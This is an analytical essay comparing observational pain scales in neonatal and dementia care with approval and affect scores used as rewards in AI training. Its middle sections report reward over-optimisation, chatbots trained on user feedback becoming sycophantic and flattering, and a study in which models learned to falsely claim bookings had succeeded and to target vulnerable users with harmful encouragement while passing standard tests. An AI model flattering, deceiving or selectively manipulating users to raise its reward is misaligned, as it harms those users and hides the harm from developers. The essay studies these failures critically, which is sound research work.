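The debate has not changed the usual verdict on sucrose. In *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of systematic reviews, Lord, Harding and colleagues (2026) judge it effective because it lowers PIPP scores by an average of 1.7 points 30 seconds after a heel prick. They also report little or no difference in heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen or pain-specific brain activity. The overview's main outcome was the pain score, so "effective" here means that sucrose lowers the score. Some studies provide even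 weaker support. In *The effectiveness of repeated sucrose for procedural pain in neonates*, all 172 preterm babies received sucrose, and the researchers took their consistently low scores as a sign that it worked. Without a comparison group, they could not tell what the scores would have been without sucrose.

A treatment may be worth continuing despite doubts about it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *When you prick me do I not cry?*, an ethics blog post about the 2010 trial, argued that withholding sucrose was riskier than continuing to give it, because repeated pain can harm a newborn's developing brain. It also warned against trusting an EEG over a baby's cries simply because the equipment is impressive. As recently as the mid-1980s, doctors commonly operated on newborns without pain relief, partly because they dismissed crying as a reflex.

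Holding a baby against a parent's bare skin has somewhat broader support. Lord and colleagues report that it lowers PIPP scores by about 3.5 points at 30 seconds. In a trial that Shiroshita and colleagues review, babies held this way also had smaller brain responses than babies held through clothing. That trial had only 27 babies and scored 2 out of 8 for quality, but masking is a less likely explanation when two different measures both improve.

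### Sedated and paralysed patients

Muscle relaxants are the clearest example of masking. Doctors use drugs such as rocuronium to keep a patient still during surgery or mechanical ventilation. These drugs paralyse the muscles but do not cause unconsciousness or relieve pain. A fully paralysed patient would score 0 on CPOT during any procedure, because the face is slack, the limbs are still, the muscles are loose and the patient cannot fight the ventilator. First10EM notes that a large dose of rocuronium makes anyone look free of pain, and that a doctor who used it for that purpose would rightly be reported.

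A paralysed patient's heart rate can still rise, but that may reflect fear or illness as well as pain. It is safer to give pain relief before any procedure that would hurt an awake person than to wait for signs that the patient cannot produce.

Sedatives are a less clear case, because a deeply unconscious patient may feel nothing, while a lightly sedated one may feel pain but hardly react. First10EM adds that doctors who sedate patients with propofol agree that a separate painkiller is essential. Gursul and colleagues cite studies in which sedated infants showed little pain behaviour although blood-flow measurements still picked up pain-related brain signals. As with the newborns whose faces stayed still, these signals do not prove that the infants were suffering.

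In dementia care, treatment can mask pain without anyone intending it. *Pharmacological Treatment of Pain and Agitation in Severe Dementia* says that doctors treat agitation linked to unrelieved pain with antipsychotics, which may increase the risk of death. GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, describes these drugs as modestly effective against aggression and psychosis over 6 to 12 weeks. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* reviews a study in which nursing-home residents with major behavioural disturbances received more sedatives, while high scores on a pain scale did not lead staff to give painkillers. The study grouped different kinds of painkillers together, including some not given for pain, so it is weak evidence of how often masking happens.

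The woman in the PAINAD example scored 7 when an aide moved her out of bed. Suppose her hip is sore, but a doctor blames her behaviour on dementia and prescribes a sedating antipsychotic. At the next transfer she breathes fast (1) and frowns (1), but she makes no sound, does not push the aide away and seems to need no comforting, so her score falls to 2. Paracetamol could have lowered her score by the same amount by easing the pain in her hip.

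Staff could look for changes that only one of the two drugs would cause. If her pain has eased, she may stand more readily, eat better and stay alert. If she is only sedated, she is more likely to doze through the day and move less. Everyday activities are an imperfect check, because the Norwegian treatment group as a whole did not improve on them even though its pain scores fell. But if a patient's pain score falls and she also does less, staff should take a second look at her medication.

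### Pain scores as hospital targets

Hospitals have also had trouble when they made low pain scores a goal. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns patients who rated their own pain, so it does not show that anyone's expressions were masked. The scores may have been accurate while the effort to lower them caused other harm.

The targets responded to real undertreatment. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards requiring them to assess and manage pain. Many hospitals then asked patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 and based treatment on the rating. Untreated pain is still a problem among patients who cannot easily report it. Mancinetti, Travaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults*, studied 292 people with dementia admitted to an Italian hospital. Of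 the 182 who scored 2 or more on PAINAD, only 37 (20%) were taking painkillers when they arrived. Some of the other 145 were probably not in pain, since laboured breathing adds to a PAINAD score and the most common reasons for admission were pneumonia and respiratory failure. But false positives are unlikely to account for all of them.

The best-known warning about numerical targets is *The Efficacy and Safety of Pain Management Before and After Implementation of Hospital-Wide Pain Management Standards* (Vila et al., 2005), which compared a Florida cancer hospital's records from before and after staff began to treat pain according to patients' numerical ratings. Patients became more satisfied with their pain care, but cases of opioid over-sedation, in which a patient becomes dangerously drowsy and may stop breathing properly, rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days.

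That is about one extra case for every 7,400 days, so the harm was rare. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes, such as better reporting. But in 94% of the cases, staff had already recorded that the patient was becoming less alert. They had the information they needed to hold back the next dose, but a pain rating does not include alertness.

The American Society for Pain Management Nursing has since opposed prescribing opioid doses based on pain intensity alone. Two patients may both rate their pain at 8, but one may be wide awake and used to opioids, while the other is drowsy and has never taken them. The same dose could be too small for the first and dangerous for the second.

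Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, created another incentive by basing part of hospitals' payments on a patient survey. The survey asked how often staff had controlled the patient's pain well and how often they had done everything they could to help. The answers reflect satisfaction as well as pain, and critics feared that hospitals would raise their scores by prescribing more opioids, much as a chatbot can raise its approval through flattery. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop the pain questions from the payment formula. It said it knew of no studies linking them to opioid prescribing, but wanted to remove any pressure doctors might feel. The survey's pain questions were then changed to ask whether staff had talked with patients about their pain, and the agency later dropped those too.

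## What happens when approval or affect becomes the training target

Hospitals that wanted higher survey scores had only a few tactics to try, and their staff would have refused some of them. An AI system in training can try many thousands of answers, including some that score well for the wrong reasons. A score that was reasonably accurate when researchers tested it can therefore become much less accurate once a system learns from it.

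### The best of 100 answers

Best-of-N selection shows the effect in its simplest form. The policy writes N answers to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Suppose that the answers' scores and their true value to the user both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a correlation of *r* between them. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

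expected true value = *r* × score.

The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the expected true gain is about 2.5 × *r* standard deviations. The gain would be 1.8 if *r* were 0.72, the PAIC15's correlation with PAINAD, but 0.2 if *r* were 0.09, its correlation with residents' own ratings. A developer who had checked a reward only against a similar score might expect a gain of 1.8 and get 0.2.

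Choosing from more answers widens the gap between the score and the truth.

| Answers to choose from | Score of the winner | True gain if *r* = 0.72 | True gain if *r* = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The true gain never falls in this model, so a poor score wastes effort but does no harm. In experiments, a poor score can do harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes tests in which a "gold-standard" reward model replaced people, so the researchers knew the true value of every answer. They trained other reward models to imitate its labels, then selected answers or trained policies with those imitations. Beyond a certain point, raising the imitation's score lowered the true score. This over-optimisation occurred with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and larger policies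 over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a curve to the highest true gain that a reward model can deliver when trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The curve rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data helps, but each doubling adds less than the one before. The true rewards in these tests departed from a normal distribution, especially at the extremes, where the best of 100 answers comes from, so the figure of 2.5 × *r* is a rough guide.

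Both sets of experiments used a model's scores as the ground truth. They therefore show how far an imitation of that model can diverge from it, but not how far people's approval diverges from their welfare.

### Errors that the policy can cause

The model above treats the errors in a score as random. But a policy can also cause these errors, for instance by flattering the user, and training will reward it for doing so.

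In an invented example, answers differ in how useful they are and how much they flatter, and the two are unrelated. People's ratings respond to both:

score = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.8 × flattery,

benefit to the user = usefulness − flattery.

Usefulness has a standard deviation of 1 across the policy's answers. The standard deviation of flattery is only 0.25 at first, but it rises to 1 as the policy learns to flatter much more in some answers than in others.

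| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and benefit | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Gain in usefulness from the best of 100 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Gain in flattery | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain in benefit | 2.2 | −0.5 |

A developer who tested the score on the early policy would find a strong correlation of 0.84, and that result would be accurate for the answers that existed at the time. The raters and the formula stay the same afterwards, yet choosing the later policy's highest-scoring answers leaves users worse off than choosing at random.

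The negative result depends on assuming that a unit of flattery does as much harm as a unit of usefulness does good. If flattery were harmless, the later policy would gain 1.5 units, still less than the early policy gained. Sugar may likewise lower a newborn's pain score without easing the pain, but nobody chose it by testing thousands of liquids to find the one that lowers the score most.

### When raters prefer agreement

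Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it endorses what a user believes even when the facts or good judgment point the other way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's choices makes this worse. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training.) For best-of-N selection, their result is

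change in the rate of agreement = *N* × covariance(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1)).

Here *A* is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and *U* is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. When *N* is large, *U*^(*N* − 1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. Sycophancy therefore increases if agreement is more common among the top answers than among the rest.

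Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers endorse a user's mistake, and that the reward model ranks those answers above all the others. Choosing the higher-ranked of two answers raises the share that endorse the mistake from 10% to 19%, and choosing the highest-ranked of ten raises it to 65%. If the policy never endorsed the mistake, selection would leave the share at zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. With light training, the change in agreement depends only on average scores, and agreement increases if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than answers that correct the user. The outcome of heavy training depends more on extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average.

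The averages, in turn, depend on how strongly raters prefer each answer as well as how often. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Suppose they prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average is

0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09.

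Raters prefer agreement in most of the comparisons, but light training would make agreement slightly less common, because a few raters who strongly reject a harmful falsehood can outweigh many who mildly enjoy hearing that they are right.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

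*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found only a weak general preference for agreement in three sets of human choices. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claims. In the set with the largest difference, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of pairs, less validating in 24.9% and equally validating in the rest, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Arena and 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right.

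The type of claim and the choice of raters made a large difference. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the diverse-values dataset slightly favoured the less validating one. This is compatible with the results of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models also favoured correction on most questions. Training on choices probably makes flattery more common on some questions and less common on others, so its overall effect depends on what people ask and who rates the answers.

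Users may favour agreement more than paid raters do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rating answers to their own questions will be more biased this way, because they share the misconception in the question. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, but it is a good reason to be wary of thumbs-up data, which always comes from the person who asked.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from rising. The developer would need a program that reliably detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and a model trained against that program could learn to exploit its mistakes. The penalty would also miss some of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about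 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

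OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so a flattering answer would raise both the reward and the test result.

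OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It still considers the thumbs data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable, but a user who enjoyed being flattered has no reason to click thumbs-down. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, pointed out that no single default personality could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. A choice of personalities might please more of them, but it would not correct a reward that favours agreement.

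### Thumbs, hearts and engagement

Meta had similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. The company's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters during a week) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all). The main reward came from a model of which answers trained annotators chose. The team also built models to predict user actions such as clicking thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

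The thumbs-up predictions agreed well with the main reward model in a small study, but Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable for direct training. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattering farewells. Users also tended to ignore early clarifying questions and click on the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest answer. And because romantic role-play and requests for images drew different proportions of positive clicks, it could predict clicks well from the topic rather than the quality of the answer.

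In version 12, the team optimised too hard even for its main reward. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the rate fell to 43.7%. In a week-long test on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

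The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large difference between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. Other developers should not copy this threshold, because it is based mainly on one failure among eight public releases. More generally, an unusually large improvement in the reward may be a sign that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward. This lesson is easier to trust than the threshold because it matches the experiments on over-optimisation.

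The reward did not cause every unwanted behavior. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, so Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta considered version 12 a failure because people used it less. It would have passed the same tests if people had used it more and felt worse.

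Other developers have trained on users' reactions and succeeded, at least by their own measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of chatbots trained partly on the predicted chance that a user would leave a "love" reaction. A moderate weight on this prediction increased such reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight by 28%. But with the heavy weight, the chatbot began to end conversations unnecessarily. If its users reacted mostly at the end, as Meta's did, it may have learned that saying goodbye draws "love" reactions. A heavy weight on a brain signal may have caused a different problem for Kim and colleagues' robot arm.

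*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a video recommendation system performed better when trained on users' real reactions than on a reward model's predictions of them. Training on real reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model, and also did better on video views and time spent in the app. This small advantage makes sense because training on real reactions avoids the reward model's errors in predicting what people will do, though it doesn't correct for any difference between what people do and what is good for them.

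### Targeting the users who reward it

A policy can earn a good average reward while harming a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about risky choices or raised political questions.

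The starting model already had safety training and behaved well in most of these situations. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the simulated user would approve. In the booking task, the booking software always failed, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

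In another version of the personal-problems task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave the others sensible advice. If, for example, encouragement gains 0.5 points of reward with the 2% and loses 0.5 with everyone else, encouraging everyone lowers the average reward by 0.48 points, while encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.01. That gain is enough for training to favour targeting the 2%, but probably too small for a developer watching the average to notice.

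Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change in the model that targeted 2% of users. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's results on those tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with a second language model worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, though, the filtering stopped the lying, but the model steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

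The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the risky-choices task was unrealistic because harmful choices always led to good experiences. The experiments therefore can't show how often a deployed chatbot would learn to behave this way. They do show that a model can learn through training to find users who reward bad behaviour, if such users exist and the conversation reveals who they are. This reverses the bias against inexpressive people in one respect, because the people whose reactions are easiest to obtain get more of the system's attention and are harmed by it.

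### Liked now, better off later?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, suggests that people sometimes don't like what is good for them, which makes all this matter more. The study used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that might disempower the user by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. Examples include confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy and writing every message a person sends to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

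The team then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that went against their values, ratings were well below average, probably because many of them already regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt it was not really theirs. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users have noticed by the time they rate, but they are much less useful for harm that comes later or that users never recognise.

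The study can't show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented conversations likely to draw out disempowering answers and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much. A reward that combines several aims may therefore avoid some of the bias in raw approval, though this one did not correct it.

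Experiments give better evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments that measured this. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher and trusted the model more. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary of this research, people were also less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic model. These effects can extend beyond the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

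Separating liking from welfare requires measuring both in the same people over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly and eager to form a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them. The table shows how the friendly versions differed from the cold ones. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the health measures are in standard deviations.

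| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | about +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | about +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Mood after each conversation, whole month | +2.5 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

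The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect in either direction. A developer who trained on ratings from the first session would reward an 11-point advantage that mostly disappeared within a month and came with no measurable gain in emotional health. Even a mood score taken just after each conversation would favour the friendly versions, although that boost also shrank over time.

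People found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time but grew more attached to them, becoming sadder about losing them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That estimate is less certain than the average ratings, and the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. But it suggests that how often people come back is a poor measure of whether they enjoy the conversations, let alone whether they benefit from them.

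Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, so the comparison shows that friendliness added little to people's health over a month, but it doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot had any effect. They also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign who had one conversation and who talked for a month. People who discussed politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than those who discussed it once, while those who discussed personal problems showed no such difference.

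*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week randomised trial, with 981 participants. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. A developer who treated heavy use as a sign of success could easily miss the smaller benefit to those users.

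Liking and welfare can also rise together. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an AI app intended to improve wellbeing. Participants used it on about three and a half days a week, although the study required only two. By the sixth week, they reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The trial was short and relied on self-reports, but the result counts against any general claim that people are drawn to AI that does them no good. Frequent use accompanied these benefits, but it would have been a misleading sign for Kirk and colleagues' friendliest chatbots if people had kept returning to them out of attachment. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only because they also asked participants how they felt.

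## Whether the comparison with the clinic holds, and what practice it supports

A care-home resident with advanced dementia is not much like a chatbot user, and a nurse is not much like a training algorithm. Whether the clinical findings carry over to AI depends on an argument with three premises:

1. An affect score used in training, like a pain score, infers an inner state from outward signs.
2. The errors of pain scales come from that inference, not from nurses or paper forms.
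3. Training exploits errors in a score harder than bedside use does.

If all three are true, developers should not use an affect score as the sole reward when they have validated it only in the ways usual for pain scales, by comparing it with a similar score or checking that it changes when something unpleasant happens. The conclusion also assumes that mistakes could do serious harm, as they could with a companion robot for people with dementia but not with a video-game character trained only on smiles.

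### Most users can speak

Most people who use AI can say how they feel, and many already give deliberate feedback. A thumbs-up is closer to self-report than to a grimace, because the user chooses to give it and knows roughly what it means.

But the meaning of a self-report depends on the question. A patient who points to 6 on a pain thermometer has been asked about pain, while a user who clicks thumbs-up has been asked to rate an answer and may be responding to its tone, its length or the fact that it agreed with them. A developer who treats the click as a sign of wellbeing is still making an inference, though from a judgment instead of a facial expression.

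The form of the question also affects the answer. *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia* (2025), a review of research in nursing homes, describes a study by Closs and others in which many people who said they had no pain then indicated some on a pain scale. A thumbs-up button may likewise miss discontent that a more careful question would reveal.

The premise about inference therefore holds for scores computed from faces, voices, brain signals and the tone of messages, and partly for clicks, but not for a direct question such as "Do you feel better or worse than before this conversation?" Direct answers would still be risky to use as a reward, but they are a much better check on a reward than a second score computed from the same messages.

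Some users, such as toddlers with a talking toy or people with dementia who live with a robot, do resemble the patients in the pain studies. Developers still should not assume that asking these users is useless. In the study by Closs and others, two-thirds of participants with moderate or severe dementia could use a simple self-report scale.

### Would better sensors help?

Some errors on pain scales come from the observer or the scoring form. Nurses' scoring drifts over time, and an item with a maximum score of 2 can't register any increase beyond that. Software can apply the same rule every day, use a finer scale and monitor patients all night. Because pain comes and goes, constant monitoring could catch episodes that a five-minute observation misses.

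The app PainChek scans a patient's face for pain. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration classified its adult version through the "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of medical device (Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment*). A person still scores most of its items by hand, so the app removes only part of the human judgment.

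In the London hospital study by Sampson and colleagues, two raters used PainChek on the same patients at the same time. Their total scores correlated at 0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement. The app also classifies each total as no pain, mild, moderate or severe. At rest, the raters' categories matched 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.15 because nearly everyone was rated "no pain" and the raters would have matched about 74% of the time by chance. A statistic designed for such lopsided categories gave 0.76, so kappa probably understates the agreement.

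Six of the hand-scored items require a week's knowledge of the patient, such as whether their sleep has changed. Leaving these items out raised the correlation between raters from 0.71 to 0.78 when patients were at rest. It also makes the app easier to use on a hospital ward, but it removes the items that compare patients with their usual selves.

The bigger problem is that Sampson and colleagues did not compare the app with patients' own answers. PainChek totals at rest correlated at 0.76 with the Abbey Pain Scale, another observational scale, but the same rater completed the Abbey scale, PAINAD and PainChek for each patient. The totals also correlated at about 0.56 with a scale of uncomfortable symptoms in general. Getting out of bed can frighten or exhaust someone as well as hurt them, so higher scores after movement do not show that the app can distinguish pain from other discomfort,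 as Sampson and colleagues suggest it may.

Fully automatic systems have a different weakness. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compared the results of FaceReader, a commercial program, with those of trained human coders on 400 five-second videos of 40 healthy adults receiving painful heat.

| Facial movement | Share of coders' detections that the software also found | Share of the software's detections that matched the coders' |
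|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows | 63% | 67% |
| Tightened eyelids | 36% | 44% |
| Closed eyes | 71% | 19% |
| Average of 20 movements | 36% | 43% |

In earlier tests, mostly on young actors posing emotions, both measures were about 70%. Real pain is harder to read than acted emotions. The version tested is now several years old, and newer programs are probably better at detecting small movements.

Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the software could detect pain, because it was judged against what human coders saw. The researchers also excluded 44 of the original 126 people because their faces did not respond consistently to the heat. Those 44, like the blank-faced shoulder patients, are the people whose pain a camera is most likely to miss.

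Combining several signals may do better. El Othmani and Naouali (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, built a detector that uses the face, variations in heart rate and the skin's response to sweat. To avoid labelling recordings of real people in pain, they trained it on 50,000 artificial cases and then adapted it with unlabelled real recordings. It was right 78.3% of the time on recordings of people receiving painful heat, compared with 87.5% for a detector trained on labelled examples. On 120 newborns the figure was 81.5%, but with wide uncertainty.

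The artificial faces make movements that earlier studies linked to pain, and the body signals come from models of how the nervous system responds to it. The detector is therefore based on its designers' idea of what pain looks like. A child who goes still and quiet in pain does not fit that idea, so generating another 50,000 similar cases would not help the detector recognize that child's pain.

Accuracy figures also depend on the labels. In heat experiments the label is often the strength of the heat, and in video collections it is often a coder's score for the face. Neither records what the person felt. Detectors tend to do worse on video collections they were not trained on. El Othmani and Naouali list average errors of 0.68 to 0.98 for detectors trained and tested on one collection, and 2.31 for a detector trained on that collection and tested on another. Differences in how the collections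 score pain may explain part of the gap.

Research on the signs of pain gives developers an uneven basis. Smrke and colleagues list how each of the 34 dementia studies they reviewed identified signs of pain and what it checked them against. Twenty-nine of the studies relied only on human observers. For 16, they list no measure used to validate the signs.

Better sensors can therefore reduce drift, ceiling effects and missed movements, but greater precision alone cannot distinguish a frightened grimace from a painful one or detect pain in a face that does not move. The premise that errors come from the inference does not hold for every error, but it does hold for those that better equipment is least likely to fix.

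### Large numbers and gentle training

A developer may have millions of users, whereas a pain study may have 60 patients. Random errors largely cancel out in such large numbers, but systematic errors do not. Suppose a developer compares two styles of answer by their average affect scores, with *n* users for each:

observed difference = true difference + difference in systematic error + noise.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*).

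In an invented example, plain answers benefit users by 0.05 more than gushing ones, but users thank the chatbot more warmly for gushing answers, which raises the gushing answers' score by 0.10. With 100 users for each style, the noise is about 0.14, and the developer would wrongly choose the gushing style about 64% of the time. With a million users for each, the noise falls to about 0.001, and the developer would make that mistake practically every time.

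Random errors in ratings can also become systematic. If a few annotators happen to overrate answers that contain a certain phrase, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to reward that phrase. It will then give undeserved reward whenever the phrase appears, and the policy can learn to use it. Such errors become rarer with more ratings, but they can persist in unusual conversations, where there are few ratings to average.

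Developers can also train more gently, by giving the affect score a small weight or stopping early. Many add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. In the simplest version, when two answers are equally good in every other way, full training changes the odds of choosing one over the other to

new odds = old odds × e^(*w* × *d* / *β*),

where *d* is the difference in their affect scores, *w* is the weight on that score, and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

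Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 5% of its answers and a flattering answer scores 2 points higher. With *β* at 1, a weight of 0.1 raises the share of flattering answers to 6%, a weight of 1 raises it to 28%, and a weight of 2 raises it to 74%. A small weight limits the damage, but it limits the benefit in the same way, because a comforting answer that deserves its 2 extra points gains no more than a flattering one.

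To stop early, a developer has to know when the true reward begins to fall. Researchers could see this in the over-optimisation experiments, but a developer who has only the affect score will see that score keep rising. The developer therefore needs another measure, such as regular surveys of people using the latest version.

The premise about training therefore holds for systematic errors under strong training. Under weak training the danger may be small, especially if other rewards counteract the errors. That is a good objection to banning affect scores from training altogether, but not to the narrower conclusion that an affect score should not be the sole reward. If it were, nothing else in training would favour a helpful answer over one that merely gets a good reaction.

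### How clinicians use a score

In clinical guidance, a pain score is one piece of evidence in a longer process. *Identification, assessment, and management of pain in patients with advanced dementia* (Malotte and McPherson, 2016) describes five steps: ask the patient, look for likely causes of pain, observe behaviour, ask people who know the patient, and try a painkiller. Herr and colleagues call the order of assessment a hierarchy.

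An illustrative case from Saravanan and colleagues shows why no single step is enough. Mrs L, an 84-year-old with moderate dementia, resisted bathing, yelled when staff moved her and paced about. Staff first put this down to her dementia. A clinician then considered her daughter's observations, her medical history, a physical examination and the link between much of her behaviour and movement, which together pointed to osteoarthritis. After staff treated her pain and checked the result, she became less agitated and took more part in her care.

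A nurse who had only a PAINAD total would have known that Mrs L was distressed but not why. Her medical history would have shown the nurse that she had arthritis, but not whether it hurt that morning. Malotte and McPherson include the history because people with dementia have painful conditions at least as often as other older people. In *Assessing Pain in Older Adults with Dementia* (2007), the nursing researcher Ann Horgas goes further and advises staff to assume pain when a patient has a condition or procedure that usually causes it. This advice helps inexpressive patients most because it does not depend on their facial expressions.

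The family says whether the behaviour is unusual for this person, and DisDAT and the revised FLACC record individual baselines for the same purpose. If pain still seems likely, Horgas recommends giving a painkiller for a limited period, with a PAINAD score before and after, while staff keep looking for other causes.

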